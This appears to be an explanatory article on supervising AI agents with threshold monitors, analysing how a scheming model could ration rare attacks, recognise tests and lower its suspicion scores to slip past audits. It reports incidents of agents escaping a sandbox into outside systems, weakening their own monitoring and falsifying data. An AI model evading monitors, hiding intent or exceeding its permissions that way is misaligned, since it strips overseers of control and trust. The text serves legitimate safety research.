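# Rare attacks by a scheming AI model against threshold-based monitoring

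## How a threshold monitor works, and the game it creates

Threshold monitoring is a way of supervising an AI system that acts more often than people can check. A second program, the monitor, scores each action by how suspicious it looks, and people examine only the actions that score highest. Banks screen card payments for fraud similarly. The method matters most for AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks on a computer by running commands, editing files and calling other software. A company that runs many agents soon records more activity than its staff could read.

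A monitor can easily catch harmful actions that are common or clumsy. It has more difficulty with a model that does harm deliberately and rarely. In this setting, an attack is one deliberate harmful action by the monitored model, and the attack rate is the share of the model's actions that are attacks. At an attack rate of one in a million, the monitor has only one chance in a million actions to catch an attack. The usual candidate for such behaviour is a scheming model, which deliberately behaves well when watched in order to pursue a hidden aim later.

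### One action, from model to auditor

Suppose a coding agent is fixing a failing test and runs a command that widens access to a folder of customer records. The monitor, usually another language model, receives the user's request, the command and its result. It often also receives the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning the agent writes before it acts. The monitor returns a suspicion score, which is higher when the action looks more like an attack. On a scale from 0 to 1, this command scores 0.83. The operator has set the threshold, the score above which an action is audited, at 0.7. The command joins a queue, and a person later reads the record to work out what the agent did and why.

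That last step, in which a human examines one action, is called an audit. Analyses usually assume that an audit reveals an attack if there is one, which overestimates auditors. OpenAI concedes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied its flagship model, that for some subtle misbehaviour the actions alone will not show whether a mistake was honest or strategic.

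A score above the threshold is only a reason to investigate. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers whose agents the company monitors, defines a flag as a sign that the agent's actions need review, and warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work. The monitor it describes runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before anyone identifies a concern, and stopping the agent does not undo what it has already done. In the example, an audit might close the folder again but could not recall records that someone had already copied.

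A threshold monitor scores the model's actions throughout deployment, which is called live monitoring. The alternative is an upfront audit, in which people examine a sample of the model's behaviour before deploying it. However, a sample of practical size will usually contain no examples of a very rare attack.

The audit budget, meaning the share or number of actions that humans can examine, limits how low the operator can set the threshold. In a test described in the Astra card, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past coding work, had the new model continue each one in a simulated workspace, and graded the results for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Only 34 reached level 3 or above. Another 13.62 percent landed at level 1 or 2, where the typical fault is something like overstating success. Lowering the threshold from level 3 to level 1 would therefore increase the number of cases to audit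 more than 200-fold, from 34 to about 7,400.

Two more quantities describe how well the system performs. The false-positive rate is the share of honest actions that score above the threshold. When attacks are rare, it largely determines how much of the audit budget goes to honest actions. The catch probability is the chance that the monitor flags a given attack and a human audits it. If the monitor flags 80 percent of attacks and the auditors have time to review a random half of the flags, the catch probability is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent.

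### The game between auditor and model

So far we have treated the attack as fixed. A scheming model would adapt to the monitor, and the operator would have to allow for that when setting the threshold. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is the natural tool for this.

The auditor chooses an audit policy, the rule that turns suspicion scores into decisions to audit. The rule might be "audit everything above 0.7", or it might use a randomized threshold, drawn separately for each action, so that actions with higher scores are more likely to be audited. The policy must fit the audit budget. The model chooses whether to attack, when, and in what form, and the form affects the score. Each combination of choices leads to an outcome, and each side's payoff is a number for how good or bad that outcome is for it. Assigning payoffs to a model assumes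 only that its behaviour shifts with the consequences as if it were pursuing something.

A very small version of the game has a single action and no suspicion score. Using invented numbers, suppose the auditor loses 1 for the time an audit takes and 10 if an attack goes unaudited. An audit comes soon enough to prevent the harm. The model gains 1 from an attack that succeeds and loses 4 from one that the auditor catches, perhaps because the operator then withdraws it from use. It gets 0 for honest work.

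| | Model attacks | Model stays honest |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor audits | auditor −1, model −4 | auditor −1, model 0 |
| Auditor does not audit | auditor −10, model +1 | auditor 0, model 0 |

A player's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what the other player does. If the model attacks, the auditor's best response is to audit, because it then loses 1 instead of 10. If the auditor audits, the model's best response is to be honest. But auditing an honest model gains the auditor nothing, so the auditor would rather skip the audit, and then the model does best to attack. No pair of fixed choices is therefore stable.

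A mixed strategy, in which a player chooses at random with probabilities fixed in advance, breaks this circle. If the auditor audits with probability *q*, the model's average payoff from an attack is (1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 4 = 1 − 5*q*, which is zero at *q* = 1/5. If the model attacks with probability *p*, the auditor loses an average of 10*p* by skipping the audit and 1 by auditing, and these losses are equal at *p* = 1/10. At these probabilities, neither side gains by changing its odds, which game theorists call an equilibrium. The auditor loses an average of 1 per action, the same as if it audited everything.

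The auditor can do better by committing, which means fixing an audit policy first and letting the attacker respond to it. Suppose the auditor announces that it will audit one in four actions, chosen at random and not revealed in advance, and the model has good reason to believe the announcement. An attack is now worth 1 − 5/4 = −1/4 to the model, so its best response is to be honest. The auditor's average loss falls to 0.25, all of it from the audits themselves. This works because the auditor gives up the freedom to react. When the model is honest, every audit looks like a waste, but if the auditor stopped auditing for that reason, the attacks would return.

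If the budget lets the auditor check only one case in ten, an attack is worth 1 − 5/10, or +0.5, to the model, and no announcement within that budget will deter it. Suspicion scores let the auditor focus audits where attacks are most likely, which raises the probability of catching one without more audits. They also give the model an incentive to make its attack look less suspicious, and much of the later analysis depends on this incentive.

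The −4, the model's penalty for being caught, is the least certain number in the table. An operator can roughly price an hour of an auditor's time or a leaked database, but nobody knows how large the penalty is for a model, or whether "penalty" describes anything in it at all. The break-even audit rate depends directly on this number, rising from one in five to one in two if the penalty is 1 instead of 4.

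### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI runs a live monitor over the coding agents its employees use. When the company described the system in March 2026, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time. It read full conversations, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, for about 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic. More severe cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

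The Astra card describes how the company grades what its monitor finds. Level 3 is for misbehaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4, the highest, is for behaviour that the monitor judges to be part of a broader misaligned plan, and is the closest level to scheming. These levels serve as a suspicion score, although they combine how bad the act would be with how much it looks like part of such a plan.

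The system has since grown. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* sets out the layers that the company described on 29 October 2026. Classifiers that need little computing power first screen most traffic by reading the model's internal activity. Internal coding traffic skips that step and goes straight to a language model that reviews the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If this reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the same announcement, adds that on sensitive workloads another automated stage compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. Human attention is scarce, so the operator uses a lot of computing power to limit how much people have to review.

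According to secondary reports on the March disclosure, five months of monitoring covered tens of millions of trajectories (a trajectory is the full record of one agent's run) and produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level, level 4. Those reports are the only source for the first two figures. OpenAI supports the third with a qualification, writing in the later Astra card that level 4 has only ever triggered as a false positive or in synthetic tests of the monitor. It is therefore safer to read the zero as meaning that there were no confirmed cases.

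The synthetic tests show that the monitor can raise a top-level alert, but how reassuring the absence of such alerts is depends on how likely real attacks are to trigger them. If the monitor gives its highest rating to each real attack with probability *d*, independently of the others, then the chance of seeing no top-level alert after *N* attacks is (1 − *d*)^*N*. If *d* is one half, ten attacks would produce no top-level alert only about once in a thousand times, so seeing none would be strong evidence that few or no attacks took place. If *d* is one in a hundred, ten attacks would produce no top-level alert about 90 percent of the time. Synthetic attacks give an estimate of *d* for similar attacks, but *d* is unknown for attacks by a model that is trying to look innocent. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a model that had found one kind of attack the monitor misses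 could use it again. In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, and the company reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals less than its predecessor's did.

The zero also covers only the traffic that the monitor read. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Diario TI reports that the episode began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors on, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape in the recording, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. No outside party has published a check of OpenAI's reconstruction. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)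 reports that by November 2026 the company had extended monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools.

A serious event can also be rated below the top level. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which coding agents weakened the monitoring around ordinary engineering work. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company gave neither case the top rating and could not yet explain the behaviour. Counting only the highest-level alerts would leave out both cases.

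### Whether any model is known to scheme

Laboratory tests have produced behaviour that resembles scheming. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. They put leading models through artificial situations designed to bring out covert misbehaviour, then trained against it, which reduced the behaviour significantly but did not eliminate it. Apollo defines scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. This is broader than the definition above, because it includes a model that hides one bad act without first behaving well to win trust. A positive result in Apollo's sense therefore may not be a case of patient, calculating scheming.

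OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* explains why the result is also hard to interpret. A scheming agent by definition tries to hide its misalignment, so a model that stops misbehaving after such training may have lost the tendency or learned to conceal it better, and its test scores look the same either way. The model may also recognize that it is being tested. In research on models that reason about their own situation, OpenAI notes that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

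The 2026 evidence on Astra is ambiguous in the same way. In a simulated research task, Apollo found that the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, about half of Astra's samples contained remarks showing that it thought it was being tested. Apollo, which had three days for the work, declined to treat the low rates as substantial evidence either way. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A drop that large looks more like overreach on an assigned task than pursuit of a hidden aim. The institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

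OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about how they are being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. If these models were scheming, we would expect them to behave better in tests. The finding doesn't rule out scheming, and the post also says that some consequential failures may be too rare to appear in routine traffic.

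Real incidents also look different from patient scheming. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face break-in mainly to an internal research model working under reduced safeguards, and describes agents that used unauthorised channels, exploited shared infrastructure and entered third-party systems. This was a burst of activity in pursuit of a test score, which is very different from a rare, well-timed attack. In September 2026 the company published six more cases from training and evaluation, including agents that uploaded files without permission. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Reports Six New Cases Of AI Models Showing Misaligned Behavior* (2026), all six involved unreleased or research models, and OpenAI said the cases did not show that such behaviour was frequent.

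None of this evidence shows a deployed model deliberately rationing its attacks. A low attack rate would not show it either, since Astra's 17 falsifications in 10,000 separate runs could reflect a weak tendency to falsify occasionally, with no plan connecting one run to the next. To demonstrate rationing, an experimenter would have to vary the probability of being caught and find that the attack rate changes in response. The tests described here instead measured how often a model misbehaves under given instructions. Nearly all the figures from real use come from one company's account of its own monitors.

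The scheming attacker is an assumption used to test an audit policy, even though such a model may never appear. It exposes gaps that a careless or overeager model would find only by accident. But it isn't the worst case in every respect, because audits deter only an attacker that weighs its chance of being caught. In the small game above, an audit rate of one in four would not deter a model that attacked at every step regardless of the risk, and most of its attacks would succeed until the operator withdrew it. On average, the auditor would first catch it at its fourth attack.

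## Why testing before deployment misses very rare attacks

An audit before deployment would catch a model that attacked at every step, but it would very probably miss one that attacks once in a million actions, because it samples too few actions. This holds even if the auditors make no mistakes and the model does not detect that it is being tested. If the model can tell a test from real use, it may also attack less often in the test than in deployment, and running more of the same tests will not correct for that difference.

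### The chance of finding an attack

Suppose the auditors examine *m* actions, each of which is an attack with probability *p*, independently of the others. A single action is honest with probability 1 − *p*, and all *m* are honest with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. The chance that the audit reveals at least one attack is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*, so this chance is about 1 − e^(−*mp*). This approximation depends only on *mp*, the average number of attacks in a sample of that size.

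If one action in a million is an attack, a sample of 100,000 actions contains 0.1 attacks on average, and auditors have a 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 percent, chance of finding at least one. A sample of a million actions contains one attack on average, but the chance of finding any is only 63 percent, because some samples contain two or three attacks and others contain none. For a 95 percent chance, the expected number of attacks in the sample, *mp*, must be ln 20, or just under 3, which requires about 3 million actions. At ten minutes per action, auditing them would take 500,000 hours, or nearly 280 years of work for one person.

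A model that attacks on average once per million actions has about a 90% chance of passing an audit of 100,000 actions, but it would attack about 1,000 times over a billion deployed actions.

The calculation makes two assumptions that favor the auditors. The first is that they recognize every attack they look at. If they recognize only a share *s* of those attacks, *p* becomes *sp* in the formula, so auditors who miss half of them need 6 million actions instead of 3 million. The second is that the actions are independent. Whether a coding agent attacks may depend mostly on its task, in which case 100,000 actions drawn from 1,000 long tasks give the auditors closer to 1,000 chances to catch an attack than 100,000.

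### What a clean audit rules out

The formula can also run backwards, from a result to a limit on the attack rate. Suppose the audit of *m* actions finds nothing. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with that result is the one at which a clean sample would turn up only 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−*mp*) equal to 0.05 gives *mp* ≈ 3, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*m*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients. After 100 operations without the complication, a surgeon can put the risk at no more than about 3 percent, but can't conclude that it never happens. They credit the rule to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983.

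The 95 percent describes the audit method, which would find no attacks less than 5 percent of the time if the true rate were above 3/*m*. It does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 3/*m*, because that probability also depends on what the auditors had reason to believe before the audit.

| Actions audited | Chance of finding an attack if the rate is one in a million | Upper limit on the rate after a clean audit | Attacks in a billion actions at that limit |
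|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 333 | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 1 in 3,333 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 33,333 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 in 333,333 | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The last column matters most to an operator, who cares more about the number of attacks than the rate. To get that number down to one over a deployment of *N* actions, the auditors would have to test the model on 3*N* actions before deploying it.

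### OpenAI's simulated deployments

OpenAI has used language models to make pre-deployment audits larger, and has also tried to make them more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), which OpenAI published in June 2026, describes the method.

The researchers start from recent user conversations with the current model. They pick a user's message at random and delete everything after it. The model awaiting release then writes the next reply. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Graders, which are language models with fixed instructions, count instances of the kinds already listed, and the resulting rate is the forecast for the new model. After release, the team runs the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast. The replay of employees' coding tasks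 in the Astra card follows the same pattern.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them from GPT-5.4. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task. None of these is an attack in the sense used here, but they offer an unusual chance to compare rates measured before release with those that followed.

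The forecasts were fairly good. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would give a forecast of 15 or about 6.7.

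However, assuming that nothing changes between releases takes far less computation and predicted GPT-5.4's rates about as well as simulation did. The team had registered in advance its main hypothesis that simulation would do better, and the data did not support it. Simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. In the 11 categories where rates had really changed, it came closer in 8. The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and replaced them on 20 April. The final forecasts were therefore made after the release, but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

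The largest error was in forecasting what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and real traffic contained 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. When they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so that users' requests were the same in both, most of the large errors remained. They estimate that with a perfect environment the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

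This matters for rare attacks because the rule of three assumes that the rate in the test equals the rate in deployment. A clean run of a million replies normally means the rate is at most about 3 in a million. If the test understates the true rate 21-fold, the rate in deployment could be as high as 63 in a million after the same clean run. An ordinary engineering mismatch was enough to make the test understate the rate, and nothing suggests that GPT-5.4 was hiding its calculator use.

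#### How rare is too rare

The study also shows that a practical audit can rule out less than the ideal formula suggests. The team predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's real traffic at a rate of 0.00286 percent or more, about one in 35,000. With a sample of 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would give a limit of one in 233,000, nearly seven times lower. The rule of three needs only one example, but the team assumed that its audit would reliably surface a kind of misbehaviour nobody was looking for once the sample contained ten. It also allowed for up to ten new kinds and divided a 5 percent risk of error among them, which left a 0.5 percent chance of missing each one. A behaviour must have about 20 expected examples to appear at least ten times with that much certainty, and 20 in 700,000 is 0.00286 percent.

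The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. Even taken at face value, that result leaves room for almost 28,600 cases of an unknown misbehaviour in a billion conversations. The assumption about ten examples is also hard to check. The evidence for it is one retrospective success, in which the audit would have surfaced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because the behaviour was relatively common. Ten disguised attacks that differ from one another might not be recognised as the same kind of misbehaviour.

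OpenAI does not expect its method for measuring rates before release to work below about one in 200,000 messages. The paper gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. That simulation would contain 0.1 such failures on average, so the chance of seeing at least one is 9.5 percent. Raising the chance to 95 percent would take 30 million simulated conversations, more than twenty times the number in the study. That would be expensive, though perhaps not out of reach for a company that can buy more computing power more easily than it can hire auditors. For a failure that occurs once in a billion conversations, the same 95 percent chance would take 3 billion simulated conversations.

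The researchers suggest sampling more heavily from situations where a failure is likely and then correcting the estimate for the bias. This can catch much rarer failures with the same sample size if the testers know which situations those are. It does not help with failures that depend on something the old conversations never contained, such as a tool the previous model didn't have.

#### Agents are harder to simulate

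The method is hard to apply to agents, which would carry out most of the attacks that worry operators. An agent's next step depends on the state of files, networks and other programs, which researchers usually cannot reconstruct exactly. Running an unreleased model on the live systems instead would risk causing the harm that the test is meant to forecast.

The team had another language model simulate the replies that the tools would have given, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was shown a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated ending only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce, after the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool replies and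 read-only access to network services. This is good evidence that the simulations are realistic, at least as judged by GPT-5.4. But even if all 120,000 sessions contained no attacks, that would only put an upper limit of one in 40,000 sessions on the attack rate.

### When the model recognizes the test

So far we have assumed that the model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. If it recognizes some tests and holds back in them, the audit measures the wrong attack rate. Let *q* be the rate at which the model attacks when it believes a situation is real. Suppose it recognizes a share *a* of the tests, mistakes a share *b* of real situations for tests, and never attacks when it believes it is being tested. Its attack rate is then (1 − *a*)*q* in the audit and (1 − *b*)*q* in deployment.

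Williams and colleagues measured something close to *a* and *b* for GPT-5.2. They gave a fresh copy of the model complete records of its own runs and asked it to classify each as real traffic or an evaluation. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the runs in each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations and 5.12 percent of simulated ones. They also used two monitors that read the model's chain of thought. One checked for explicit statements that the model was undergoing a test of its alignment, meaning whether its aims match its developers' intentions, and the other for any reasoning about how the model is overseen or graded.

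| Source of the runs | Classified as an evaluation when asked | States that it is in an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for exploiting flaws in scoring | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

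With *a* at 99 percent and *b* at 5.4 percent, the attack rate in testing is about one ninety-fifth of the rate in deployment. A model that attacks once in a million deployed actions would attack about once in 95 million test actions, and the number of test actions needed for 95 percent confidence would rise from 3 million to more than 280 million. If the model recognizes every test, no number of test actions is enough.

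But that calculation probably overstates the problem for GPT-5.2. A model that can classify a record correctly when asked may not think about the question in the middle of a task. Much of the classifier's success came from obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py, and it spotted ordinary capability tests as easily as alignment tests. In the tests for scheming, the model wrote that it was in an alignment test in only 26.8 percent of runs. If it held back from attacking only in those runs, the audit would understate the attack rate by about a quarter, and a slightly larger sample would make up for it.

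A scheming model could fall anywhere between these cases, because it need not write down what it has noticed. There is some evidence that reasoning about oversight affects what models do. One of the monitors, a language model that reads GPT-5.2's reasoning, rated this influence on its decisions from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in the tests for scheming and 0.08 in real conversations. These ratings do not show whether the influence made the behaviour better or worse. Either is possible, since OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

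Simulated deployment fixes much of this problem. With *a* and *b* both close to 5 percent, the attack rates in the test and in deployment are practically equal, so the formula for *m* audited actions again needs no correction. It works because the simulated conversations begin with text that real users typed. Most of the real conversations that the model mistook for evaluations came from people who were trying out its abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

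The experiment limits this result in two ways. First, GPT-5.2 replayed conversations that an identical model had started, whereas a new model would continue conversations containing its predecessor's replies and might detect the difference. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 offer some reassurance. When it replayed GPT-5.2's conversations, it mentioned being in an evaluation 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use. Second, the classifier had to distinguish evaluations from real traffic in general and was not trained to look for traces of the simulation in particular. The equal averages show that it found no such traces, but some may still exist.

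A test needs both a large enough sample to include rare attacks and enough realism that the model doesn't recognize it as a test. If a model attacks once in a million actions, a perfectly realistic simulation of 100,000 actions has only a 9.5 percent chance of containing an attack. Even 300 million runs will contain no attacks if the model always recognizes the test.

Even a realistic test can miss a scheming model's attack, because the graders that recognize deception often depend on the model's chain of thought to reveal its intent. Williams and colleagues think this generally works today but warn that later models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure what they intend. The graders would then count an attack in the sample as honest behaviour, which has the same effect in the formula as a human auditor missing it.

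### The same limit in safety-critical software

Engineers met this problem long before language models, in the computers that fly aircraft and shut down reactors. Two papers from 1993 describe this limit on testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, uses the same formula, with *p* as the chance that a program fails on one input. Regulators and designers of such systems typically ask for a failure probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours. At one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, a single copy would run for 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would cut the average wait to 114 years.

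Language models are easier to test in one respect, because an operator can copy them cheaply and run the copies faster than real use. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their 1993 paper and noted that fast, cheap computers had already made very long simulated tests feasible for software. They argued that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulated environment is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers is right. OpenAI's study fits that prediction well. It had hundreds of thousands of conversations available, but its worst error came from the simulated environment, and its weakest assumption concerns what the graders can recognize.

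Butler and Finelli also assumed that the chance of failure per input stays constant. They pointed out that if it changes over time, testers would have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing. An ordinary program's failure rate changes with its inputs. A scheming model could also choose when to attack, or deliberately attack at a low rate, so its average failure rate during testing may be a poor guide to the risk at a critical moment.

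Combining several imperfect safeguards can get around the limit only if their failures are close to independent. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system fails only if at least two versions fail together. If the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion runs, a rate no one could have established by testing the whole system. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli discuss, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain this partly by the fact that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Similarly, three automated graders that each miss one attack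 in ten will together miss only one in a thousand if their misses are independent, but graders built from similar models may well miss the same attack.

#### What prior evidence can add

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, however, and a clean test justifies more confidence if they already had good reason to trust the system. Bayesian statistics makes this precise by assigning each possibility a starting probability and revising it as evidence comes in.

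Littlewood and Strigini first analyzed the case of an observer with no useful prior knowledge. After a system runs for a test period without failing, this observer should give even odds that it will run for the same length of time again without failing. More generally, the chance that it survives a further time *t* after a failure-free test of length *t*₀ is *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). If we count actions instead of hours and treat an attack as a failure, a million test actions without an attack would give a chance of only about 0.1 percent that the next billion contain none.

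That is too pessimistic for most purposes, because people usually know something about a system before they test it. But Littlewood and Strigini showed how much they would need to know. In one of their examples, the goal is an even chance that the system will run for a million hours without failing, and the system has passed a 1,000-hour test without a failure. To reach that goal, the observer must already believe, before the test, that the chance is 45.8 percent. The test adds only 4.2 percentage points.

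Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is scheming and attacks on average once in a million actions, and that otherwise it never attacks. Auditing 100,000 actions and finding no attack lowers that chance to 9.1 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent takes about 2.4 million audited actions without an attack, unless independent evidence already justified starting at 1 percent. If a scheming model would recognize every test and avoid attacking during it, clean audits leave the chance at 10 percent.

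Prior evidence can provide assurance against very rare attacks where testing cannot, but the assurance then depends on how strong that evidence is. One source is experience with earlier products. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n* and nothing else is known, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Four good releases in a row therefore justify only a five-in-six chance that the fifth will be good. Even this assumes that the releases are alike and that somebody knows the earlier ones were good, but nobody can yet be certain that a given language model never schemed.

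OpenAI's study gives some support for predicting a new model's behaviour from its predecessor's. For most of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, GPT-5.2's rates were a decent guide to GPT-5.4's, which is why the assumption of no change was so hard to beat. But these rates ran from a few to a few hundred per 100,000 replies, which is often enough to provide plenty of data. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and nobody could have predicted it from the previous model's behaviour.

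By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini put more emphasis on prior evidence about whether a program has the fault at all. They call the probability that it doesn't the "probability of perfection". In their view, good engineering practice is evidence about this probability, but we can learn little from it about whether a program fails once in a million hours or once in a billion. The distinction applies fairly well to scheming, since evidence about a model's training may make it more or less likely that the model has a hidden aim, while telling us almost nothing about how often a model with such an aim would attack. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that the software industry had recommended good practices for twenty years without recording how well they worked, so there was still little data for estimating the probability of perfection.

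They argued that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it, so no single number applies to all systems. When there is too little evidence to show that the software is reliable enough, their 1993 paper describes the option of designing the system so that its safety does not depend on nearly perfect software. Draft guidance for British nuclear plants at the time told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any greater reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

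Live monitoring can catch attacks that are too rare to show up in testing before deployment. If a billion actions contain 1,000 attacks and the monitor has only a 1 percent chance of catching each one, it will almost certainly catch at least one, provided its misses are independent. On average, though, the first catch would come at about the hundredth attack.

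## Whether rare behaviour can be forecast from small samples

By the time live monitoring catches its first attack, others have probably already succeeded. Several research groups have therefore tried to estimate failure rates before release, using samples too small to contain a failure. The rule of three can't do this because it only uses whether each test action was an attack. Researchers have more information if they can see a model's output probabilities, alter the model or read its internal values.

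Most of their methods measure something common and infer from it how often something rare will happen. This inference is sound if the same process produces both, but a scheming model's attacks may have little to do with its ordinary mistakes, so the inference may not hold for them.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A language model picks each word, or part of a word, at random, using probabilities it computes from the text so far. The same query can therefore get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. A query can have a small but nonzero elicitation probability even if testers never saw the behaviour when they tried that query.

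Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest values. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches, so that *Q*(1,000) is roughly the highest value in a test of 1,000 queries. The researchers found that it often grows in a regular way,

−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *C* × *n*^(−*k*),

where *C* and *k* are positive constants that depend on the model and the behaviour. Suppose *Q* is 10^−8 at one query in 100 and 10^−4 at one in 1,000. The exponent has halved while *n* grew tenfold, so it should halve again with each further tenfold step, to 10^−2 at one in 10,000 and 10^−1 at one in 100,000. A behaviour that was practically invisible in the small test would then be a real prospect in the large deployment.

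The relation comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). If the highest scores follow the Gumbel distribution, one of three forms the theory allows, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

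The researchers tested this forecasting method on models from Anthropic, using generated queries that asked for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one specified harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single run without sampling. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34 percent of cases.

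The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent, the remaining 28 percent must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. An operator with only one forecast can't tell which group that forecast belongs to.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one reply in a whole deployment would match the harmful sentence, which is closer to what an operator wants to know. When they used 1,000 queries to forecast for up to 500,000, their average error was a factor of 20. Their experiments extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking this would require generating that many.

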